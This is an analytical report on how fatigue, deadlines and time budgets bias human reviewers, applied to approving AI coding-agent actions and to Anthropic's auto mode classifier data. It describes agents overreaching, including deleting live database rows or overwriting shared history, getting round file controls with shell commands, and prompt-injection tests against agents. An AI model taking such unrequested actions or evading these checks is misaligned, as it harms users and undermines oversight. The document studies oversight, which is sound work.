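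In an early draft, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) describe the gambler's fallacy as treating cases as if they were drawn from a small urn and not put back, so that each good case drawn leaves a higher proportion of bad ones.

The reviewer in the earlier example had a d′ of 2 and the best threshold for a base rate of 1%. Suppose this reviewer wrongly believes that every batch of 100 requests contains exactly one harmful request, and adjusts the threshold to match.

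| Position in the batch | Believed chance that the next request is harmful | Catch rate | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 in 100 | 74% | 9% |
| After 3 approvals | 1 in 97 | 75% | 9% |
| After 50 approvals | 1 in 50 | 84% | 16% |

Three approvals have almost no effect on the reviewer's decisions. After 50, the reviewer is clearly more likely to catch a harmful request, but only because their threshold for rejecting requests has fallen. Over 1,000 requests, a reviewer with the lower threshold would catch about one more harmful request and reject about 70 more safe ones.

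A reviewer could also draw the opposite lesson from 50 safe requests and decide that only one in 200 is harmful. If the true rate is still 1%, the catch rate falls to 62%. People who are sure they face something like a coin toss have reason to think the rate is fixed, but a user still learning about an agent's reliability does not. That user may see a run of approvals as evidence that the agent can be trusted.

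### The parole judges

The most famous study of decisions in sequence, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), reports a much larger effect. It examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Breaks for a morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

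Danziger and colleagues suggested that deciding case after case wears judges down and leads them to leave things as they are, which means keeping the prisoner in prison. Refusals did seem to take less effort. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favorable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

This interpretation assumes that the order in which prisoners appeared was unrelated to their chances of parole. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned that assumption after interviewing people involved in the hearings and collecting another 227 decisions. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. They also learned that the board might try to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues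 replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation.

The timing of breaks could produce a decline in favorable rulings even if prisoners came in random order. Suppose a favorable ruling takes eight minutes and a refusal five, and the judge wants to eat in six minutes. A judge who can guess which cases will be long will hear a refusal before the break and postpone the favorable case to the start of the next session. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who makes no errors but plans roughly this way. The simulated rulings showed a drop similar in shape and size to the real one.

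The simulation requires judges to know something about the next case, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges saw no details in advance. Glöckner still got a drop of roughly 15% in a simulation without this foresight. That drop came from leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis did, combined with a slight tendency for neighboring rulings to agree. The published decline is therefore probably too large, but the simulations don't rule out that earlier work affected judges' decisions.

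*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller estimate for the same parole system. The team, which includes two of the original researchers, analyzed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The parole rate fell from about 60% early in a session to around 30% late in it. After adjustment for the judge, the crime, legal representation and other factors, each later position in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

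Having a lawyer can explain only a small part of this decline. Prisoners in the first three positions were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and having one went with an 18-point higher chance of parole, which together account for a difference of about three points in parole rates. The researchers also found no clear link between a case's position and its length. The decline was somewhat smaller but remained when they left out the first or last three cases.

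Hidden differences between prisoners are harder to rule out as an explanation. Prisoners who appeared later were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point per position. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the extra time these prisoners spent in prison. But the same pattern would appear if riskier prisoners tended to come later and judges rightly refused them. The researchers calculate that hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the measured ones to explain the decline, so this explanation is unlikely but not impossible.

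### Mental depletion and its failed replication

Danziger and colleagues relied on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and effortful choices draw on a limited mental resource. In a typical experiment, people do a demanding task and then perform worse on a second one. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found a standardized effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. An earlier analysis that corrected for unpublished results put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25. On the same scale, a fall in favorable rulings from 65% to 5% corresponds to an effect of 1.96.

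Ego depletion is therefore a poor explanation for a drop of that size. A short laboratory task may be much less tiring than a day of difficult decisions, so the replication does not show that such a day leaves people unaffected. Hunger, a worsening mood or ordinary fatigue could also affect a judge without any special resource running out.

Not all judges become stricter as they work. Meier and colleagues mention research by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum earlier in the day. In the parole data, judges were more likely to grant a request if they had granted the previous one, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. One decision may have influenced the next, but similar cases could also have arrived together.

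### Loan officers and food inspectors through the day

Bank records avoid some of the problems with the parole data. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021) studied credit officers at a bank whose electronic system assigned applications effectively at random among officers of suitable seniority. Officers couldn't choose the order, and the researchers checked whether repayment varied with the time of decision, in case riskier applications came at certain hours. Approvals dipped around midday and recovered later. This fits the idea that tired officers prefer to refuse because it is safer, but it doesn't fit a steady decline from morning to evening.

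For food inspectors, finding nothing wrong is easier than citing a violation. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), analyzed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations as they completed more inspections in a day, and when an inspection risked making them finish late. The records include only the violations inspectors cited, so the number they missed is unknown.

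The inspectors resemble reviewers of AI agents more closely than the parole judges do. A judge who refuses parole leaves everything as it was, but a reviewer who rejects a command has to explain the problem or find another way to finish the work. If tired people tend to choose the easier answer, fatigue should make parole judges too strict and reviewers too lenient.

Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance. The gambler's fallacy and contrast effects both predict fewer. Finding serious problems may instead have made inspectors more alert, in which case a series of clean kitchens could make them less watchful.

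### Effects to expect when nearly every request is safe

The gambler's fallacy should have little effect on most permission prompts. Chen and colleagues found it mainly among people with moderate approval rates, and their draft gives a formula for the share of decisions it reverses. If *a* is the approval rate and *s* is how much the chance of approval drops after an approval, the share is 2*sa*(1 − *a*). With the asylum judges' drop of 3.3 points, the fallacy would reverse 1.6% of decisions for someone who approves half of all cases and 0.2% for someone who approves 97%.

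The gambler's fallacy could be stronger in agent work because prompts often come seconds apart, and the bias was larger for cases close together. Some prompts are also hard to judge, like pitches at the edge of the strike zone. But any extra suspicion after a run of safe prompts would have to outweigh habituation, growing trust and the wish to finish. In Anthropic's experiment, the human catch rate was lower late in a session, whereas the fallacy would raise it, although the early and late figures came from different testers.

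The fallacy may do more harm after a rejection, because it then makes approval more likely. Harmful requests can come in clusters, for example when malicious instructions in a document lead an agent to try several routes to the same goal. A reviewer who has just rejected one of these requests should be more suspicious of the next, but the fallacy would make it seem safer. Guilt about repeatedly stopping the work could be another reason to approve.

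Contrast could help reviewers notice a risky request. A command that deletes files should stand out after 30 requests to read them. But if the requests become riskier in small steps, each one may look acceptable beside the last. Carry-over and tiredness both make continued approval more likely in a long run of safe requests. Carry-over can also occur in short sessions, because a person can repeat an answer after only a few prompts.

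Ordinary approval logs measure these effects poorly. The steps of an agent's task depend on one another, so two approvals in a row may only mean that both steps were sound. Lenient reviewers also approve more of everything, which makes consecutive answers agree even if no answer influences the next. In a better test, reviewers would see unrelated requests in random order, and the same harmful request would follow an approval for some and a rejection for others. Varying the number of safe requests before the harmful one would show whether a longer run makes reviewers more or less suspicious.

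## Time budgets and deadlines in patent examination and drug approval

Time pressure, like the order of cases, can sway a decision for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. Two American agencies have detailed records of decisions made when time is short. The Patent and Trademark Office allots its examiners a set number of hours per application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on new drugs by a set date.

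A time budget limits how much work a reviewer can put into a case, while a deadline is the time after which lateness has consequences. A reviewer with a generous budget may still rush before a deadline because they started late or because several cases are due together.

### How many hours an examiner gets

To earn a patent, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. The examiner searches the prior art (earlier patents and other publications) and compares it with the claimed invention. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching, writing any rejection and answering the applicant's arguments (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*).

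The patent office sets the hours for each application by technical field and by the examiner's pay grade on the federal General Schedule (GS). It enforces them through a quota of credits, which examiners earn by completing stages of a review. Each promotion cuts the expected time by 10% to 15%, presumably because experienced examiners should work faster. In the period Frakes and Wasserman studied, most of these allotments had not changed since 1976, except that the office added two hours to every application in 2010.

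The table shows the hours for a complex field and a simple one, along with the main result of the study.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
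| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

### The same examiner before and after promotion

Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with their own earlier records, since senior examiners might grant more patents than junior ones only because lenient people stay in the job longer. Their data cover about 1.16 million applications and 9,000 examiners, with decisions from 2002 to 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not have received better inventions.

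Patent examiners get about half as much time per application at pay grade GS-14 as at GS-7. Between those grades, the grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis treats experience. The overall grant rate averaged 68%.

The timing of the changes suggests that the cut in hours caused them. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and tended to fall again while an examiner stayed at the same grade. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had grant rates over five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If growing laxity or higher pay were the cause, rates would also have risen between promotions, since examiners get raises within a grade too. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learned to prepare a rejection in the time they had, until the next promotion cut that time.

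Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners supplied 55% of the prior-art references listed in granted patents, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5.1 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2.0 points after adjustment for experience. This share is a crude measure of search effort, and it leaves out applications that examiners turned down.

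The mix of rejections also changed. Obviousness is the slowest ground to argue because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents. Obviousness rejections fell by about five percentage points as a share of all rejections, while rejections on other grounds leveled off instead of declining.

Promotion also brings less supervision, which might explain the results without time pressure. A senior colleague must approve the decisions of examiners up to GS-13, and the last two promotions remove that check in stages. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which did not change the formal rules on supervision. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks after those promotions, but they would then have had to become stricter again over the following years to produce the decline in grant rates within each grade, which seems unlikely.

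### Were the extra patents mistakes?

A higher grant rate could mean that examiners had previously been too strict. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. Those offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Overall, 44% of the patents succeeded at both. The rate was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

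That difference understates how much worse the additional patents do, because they make up only part of the total. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 54 of every 100 applications, and half of those patents (27) succeed at both foreign offices. At GS-14, the examiner grants about 73, and 43% of them (31) succeed. Only about four of the 19 additional patents would then have passed both foreign offices. This calculation is rough because it assumes that promotion affects the grant rate for inventions with foreign applications in the same way as for all others.

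The foreign decisions still can't prove that the additional patents were invalid, because an examiner who relaxes the standard will grant weaker applications than before even if the old standard was too strict. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. If that's right, the shortage of time led to wrong grants. The records don't show whether wrong rejections also became more common.

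### Why a hurried examiner grants

In the drift-diffusion model, less reading time leads to more wrongful approvals and more wrongful rejections, but patent law shifts the errors toward approval. An application counts as valid until the examiner shows otherwise, so an examiner who can't state grounds for rejection in time has to grant the patent.

Granting a patent is also less work than rejecting an application, because a notice of allowance needs almost no justification, while the examiner has to write out even a vague rejection. A weak rejection is easy for the applicant to rebut, and the examiner then has to spend more time on the applicant's reply.

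The office also has a financial reason to be lenient. Wasserman testified to the US Senate that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examining applications. The office makes up much of the difference with fees it collects only if it grants a patent. This incentive might raise the grant rate across the office, but it can't easily explain why an individual examiner's grant rate jumps on promotion.

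Approving a permission prompt is also easier than refusing it, so time pressure should increase mistaken approvals more than mistaken refusals. The comparison with patent examination suggests only the direction of this effect, not its size, because an examiner spends hours on a case and a developer may spend seconds on a prompt.

Giving examiners more time would also have drawbacks. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. But with the same budget, the office would process fewer applications and inventors would wait longer. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has argued that more thorough examination may not be worth the money, since only a small fraction of patents reach court. Herley makes a similar argument against reading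 every security warning. Frakes and Wasserman's rough calculation favors longer examination, because they expect savings on lawsuits to exceed the additional pay.

### Rushing before the quota closes

Patent examiners can exceed their time budget on one application and make up for it on another, but they also face a deadline every two weeks, when the office checks their credits.

Patent examiners hand in much of their work at the end of the quota period, so the US Commerce Department, which oversees the patent office, has raised concerns that they procrastinate. Frakes and Wasserman (2020) caution in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* that this pattern alone doesn't prove procrastination, because an examiner could work steadily on four applications for two weeks and submit them all on the last day. Similarly, if a developer approves a dozen AI-generated plans late on a Friday, the click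 log doesn't show when they read them.

In 2011 the patent office added a continuous incentive to the two-week quota, so that timeliness would matter throughout the period. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, used this reform to study a tradeoff. Continuous incentives may prevent a last-minute rush, but they can also take away examiners' freedom to give a hard case extra time. The study draws on more than seven million applications, according to *Deadline Effects on Productivity*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary.

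A company that reviews AI plans would face the same choice. If reviewers had to answer every request within two minutes, plans would not pile up before the end of the day, but a ten-step plan that changes a live database would get no more time than a small file edit.

### The review clocks for new drugs

Before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress and outside interest groups. Drug companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA would aim to finish reviews within target times. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how these targets work.

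The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug runs from the day the company submits its application. The agency originally had 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, one that offers a significant improvement or treats a disease with no satisfactory alternative. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard period to ten months. The agency had to review 90% of applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a review had missed its deadline, finishing it quickly could no longer help the agency meet that year's target.

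Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. After the law took effect, priority drugs were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and their chance of approval fell sharply after the deadline.

Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month when the limit was 12 months, and in the tenth month after the limit became ten. Drugs submitted before 1993 showed no such peaks. This is strong evidence that the limits affected when the agency approved drugs. If difficult reviews simply took about a year, the peak would not have moved when the law changed.

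### Safety problems after approval

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and other researchers have questioned how robust the result is. The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covers a longer period and uses several methods.

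The study compares drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved at any other time. The main analysis includes 337 drugs, or 247 when the outcome is safety alerts. The 95% intervals in the table were calculated from the published standard errors.

| Event after approval | Drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
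| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form from sale | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The interval for safety withdrawals is very wide, so the deadline might be linked to a modest increase in withdrawals or a very large one. The difference in dosage forms could be due to chance, and companies often discontinue a form because it sells poorly.

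Harder cases may also be decided closer to the deadline, because reviewers can approve a clearly safe and effective drug early and leave the doubtful ones for the final weeks. The doubtful drugs might have caused more problems however long the FDA had taken. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience, but they could not measure how worried the reviewers were.

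An additional check addresses this objection more directly by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at a similar stage of review before the deadlines existed. If late approvals were riskier only because they were harder cases, the older drugs should have had similar problems. The drugs approved under deadlines did worse, which is evidence that the deadlines had an effect. However, the two eras also differ in other ways, including how well doctors and regulators detect side effects.

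Haste could also cause harm by making the instructions on a drug's label worse, even if approving the drug was right. The FDA usually settles the label's final content, including its warnings, at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, agency staff worried about having too little time at this stage to consult outside experts and finish the label. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted an advisory committee less often after the law introduced deadlines. There is weaker evidence that it consulted one less often for drugs approved just before a deadline.

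The same can happen with an AI-generated plan. In the last few minutes before a deadline, a developer might rightly approve a database migration but fail to require that the agent make a backup first.

### Approvals before holidays and at the end of the year

Regulators also rush before dates that no law requires them to meet. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers more than 8,000 approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, most of them from the 1980s or later. December accounted for 18.6% of the approvals, more than twice the average for the other months. Approvals also clustered in the last ten days of each month.

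Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in America or Europe. Official targets can't easily explain this, because they run from the day a company applies. A rush to improve the FDA's annual figures should have come in September, when its financial year ends.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the surges to regulators who want to finish pending work before a break. December surges were larger in years when the agency had approved few drugs earlier in the year. Drugs approved in the surges later had more reported side effects, including more hospitalizations and deaths, and the excess was greater for drugs approved in the busiest Decembers.

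The researchers checked whether these drugs were different from the start. The link with side effects remained after they adjusted for the disease, market size and priority status. Drugs approved in December were no more chemically novel than others. They also hadn't been under review for unusually long, as they would have been if agencies had saved the hardest cases for last. Companies didn't appear to time their applications to get a lenient December review either. If they had, American applications would have surged in February for standard drugs and in June for priority drugs, but the researchers found neither surge.

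Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure of safety because drugs that more people take attract more reports, and many side effects go unreported. Both this study and the one by Carpenter and colleagues also cover only approved drugs, so their data would not show whether regulators also rejected more good drugs before a deadline.

A rejection would also have met the deadline, so the deadline alone doesn't explain the extra approvals. The burden of proof explains less at the FDA than at the patent office, because an FDA rejection often just sends the work back to the company. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators lean toward approval because the public can count approved drugs immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. Companies and patient groups also press for approval.

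### Benefits of a faster decision

Delay can hurt patients too. Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to figures cited by KFF Health News in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. For a patient with no other treatment, an effective drug that arrives a year sooner may be worth a higher risk of side effects.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they describe this as a back-of-the-envelope figure and could not measure how many lives the same drugs saved. If regulators are usually too cautious, a hurried review might bring them closer to the right standard, but it would make little sense to relax the standard only in December.

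Both agencies have since tried to speed up their reviews. In June 2025 the FDA announced priority vouchers meant to cut the review of selected drugs from 10 to 12 months to one or two, and introduced an AI assistant, Elsa, that can summarize documents for its staff. In October 2025 the patent office announced a pilot in which software searches the prior art before an examiner begins. These AI and search tools could give reviewers more time for judgment, but reviewers would also have to catch the software's errors. The vouchers greatly shorten the deadline, and any effect on safety could take years to show.

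### Separating the budget from the cut-off

The patent study is mainly evidence about time budgets, because a promotion reduces an examiner's hours for each application but leaves the two-week quota period unchanged. The holiday surges are better evidence about deadlines, since the drugs approved in December had been under review for about as long as others. The user-fee law gave the FDA both a deadline and less calendar time, but it also paid for more reviewers, so the total hours spent on each drug may not have fallen.

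When many cases share a deadline, work can pile up and leave too little time for some of them, even if the total budget is adequate. Suppose a developer has five hours to review ten plans, or half an hour each, and all ten are due at the end. If the developer gets through only one plan in the first four hours, the other nine get less than seven minutes each. The review of a single plan can also suffer if the reviewer settles for weaker evidence as the deadline approaches, as in models with collapsing bounds.

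If reviewers have too little time for each plan, an employer has to add reviewers, send them fewer plans or accept more errors. If plans pile up before a deadline, staggering the due dates may help without adding hours.

Cohen and colleagues propose spreading drug approvals more evenly over the year. They also suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a surge get another review before the final go-ahead. An employer could do the same with an AI agent's plans by holding any irreversible step approved in the last hour of the day until someone reviews it again the next morning. The delay would do little harm in most software work, but the rule would suit urgent security fixes poorly.

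## Usage data and surveys of coding-agent users

Users of coding agents, unlike patent examiners, can choose to stop reviewing actions, and many do. The most detailed records of this come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code but also has a commercial interest in showing that agents need less supervision.

### From approving steps to letting the agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

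One reading is that people get tired of prompts and stop checking. Anthropic prefers the reading that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stopping it when something goes wrong. New users seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse an action at the prompt.

The increase in interruptions could come entirely from greater use of auto-approve, even if experienced users don't watch more closely. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest. The average would then be 5% if 20% of sessions are auto-approved and 9% if 40% are, which matches the published figures. Interruption rates for auto-approved sessions alone would help settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

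Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users had gotten enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A correction may prevent harm, but the interruption rate mainly measures how often people steer the agent.

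Watching an agent protects a user only if they can react in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user message sets off about ten actions on average, so a harmful action may be over within seconds. Long turns are also hard to monitor, because few people will watch a screen for an hour. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. He oversees them largely by checking the results.

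Experienced users may differ from new ones in other ways. They may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and people who disliked the tool probably quit long before their 750th session. Some of the growth in auto-approve may come from users who wanted it from the start but took a while to change the default. The increase in interruptions is also modest in absolute terms, since experienced users do not interrupt 91% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described them as not intervening much more often.

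Less supervision can be reasonable if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Most actions may also be easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, a model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If a tool could recognize those actions beforehand, it could prompt users only for them, or about eight times per 1,000 actions. Full auto-approve removes the prompts even for irreversible actions.

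### Approval rates and refused plans

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. These figures alone don't show whether users became less careful, because Anthropic hasn't explained how it calculated them or whether both covered the same kinds of users. Its models also changed between the two reports, and a better agent would propose fewer commands that users want to refuse.

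Users refuse plans far more often than prompts, at a rate of 39%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinize plans more. That is probably right, since someone who refuses two plans in five isn't approving by reflex. But the rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans. If one plan in 100 were harmful and users refused every harmful one, 38 of every 39 refusals would be for some other reason. If one in ten were harmful, 29 of every 39 would be.

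Many refusals probably express a preference. Anthropic had a model list the important decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A plan approval therefore covers decisions users want to make themselves, while a permission prompt usually covers one they have left to the agent.

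In the login example, the agent might propose putting all the code in one file when the developer wants two. The developer refuses, the agent revises the plan, and the developer approves it. The refusal rate is then 50%, even though neither plan was dangerous.

### Standing rules and bypassed permissions

Many users have turned off some approval prompts in their settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule gives the agent nearly as much freedom as the first, although it looks narrower, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

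The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed altogether. Overall, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes people who silenced one harmless command, so it greatly overstates how many work without prompts.

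These settings affect the approval rate, which counts only the prompts that still appear. If users write rules for commands they always approve, a larger share of the remaining prompts should be doubtful, and the approval rate should fall. If the users most likely to approve everything bypass permissions instead, their approvals aren't counted, which should also lower the rate. The 97% rate is striking because it is high despite these effects, but it covers only part of what users let agents do.

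The settings don't show why people chose them. A developer may have bypassed permissions out of annoyance, or because the agent was running on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it.

### How auto mode decides, and what it misses

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to constant approval prompts or no checks. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as "any Python program". The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, because these might lead it to approve something harmful. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a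 session, auto mode prompts the user.

In Anthropic's March tests, described earlier, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The test included only overreach that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward, so the classifier might do worse on overreach that nobody noticed.

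In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so those who read the prompt should be well placed to catch this error. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully. There may be few such people, since testers in its later experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

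Blocks alone are weak evidence that the classifier prevents harm. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions, in four turns of ten. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, about 15% of sessions would contain a false block. This estimate is rough because sessions vary and the classifier has changed since March, but Gusto's figure would be possible even if every block were a mistake.

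Auto mode spread quickly. In March, Anthropic offered it as a research preview for one type of subscription and recommended using it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large companies and cloud customers still had to turn it on. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week. By mid-November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

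Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Under the new default, later approval rates will come mostly from people who chose Manual mode, along with the prompts that auto mode passes back to users, so they won't be comparable with the 93% and 97%.

### Harm in flagged sessions

The 1,053-tester experiment used simulated danger, but Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. Between May and June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database.

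Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm the user hadn't explicitly requested at that severity level or above, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate at every severity level tested. Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

That conclusion holds only if the software flags sessions in a similar way in both modes. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions and 63 cases of serious harm each. If the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. This could happen if the software flagged sessions because of blocked attempts. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't check this or judge how much of the gap could be due to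 chance.

Users also chose their own mode, possibly based on risk. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious damage. Auto mode sessions may also run longer and include more actions, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

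Many users had rules that let agents run programs without asking, so "manual approval" may not always mean that somebody saw the harmful action. Some of the 6.3% could be due to broad rules instead of careless clicks.

Grading is also difficult because, in a manual session, the user may have clicked "approve" on the action that caused harm, and the grader has to decide whether that counts as asking for it. The classifier and the grader are both models, so they could make the same mistakes. If both wrongly label a deletion as authorized by the user, the classifier lets it run and the grader doesn't count it as unrequested harm. Having people grade a random sample from both modes, without knowing which mode each case came from, would address much of this problem.

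### Other vendors' defaults

Anthropic's figures may not apply to other coding agents, which ask for approval at different points. Before auto mode became Claude Code's default, Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six products in their study of file misuse.

| Product | Editing files in the project | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
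| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses edits | On, but can fall back to running without it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can fall back to running without it |
| VS Code Copilot (Microsoft) | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

The file columns apply to each product's built-in tools. An agent can often get around these controls with a shell command, as in 77 of the 290 reports of misuse. Under the fallback in Codex and Cursor, the product may ask the user to run a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like this lead people to turn the sandbox off.

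These differences make approval rates hard to compare. Codex doesn't request approval for ordinary edits inside the project, so many of the prompts that are easiest to approve never appear. A lower approval rate in Codex would therefore not show that its users were more careful.

OpenAI also offers Auto-review and Full Access modes for Codex. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare its products with OpenAI's in 72 scenarios where outside material contained malicious instructions. Each scenario ran ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19% with Full Access.

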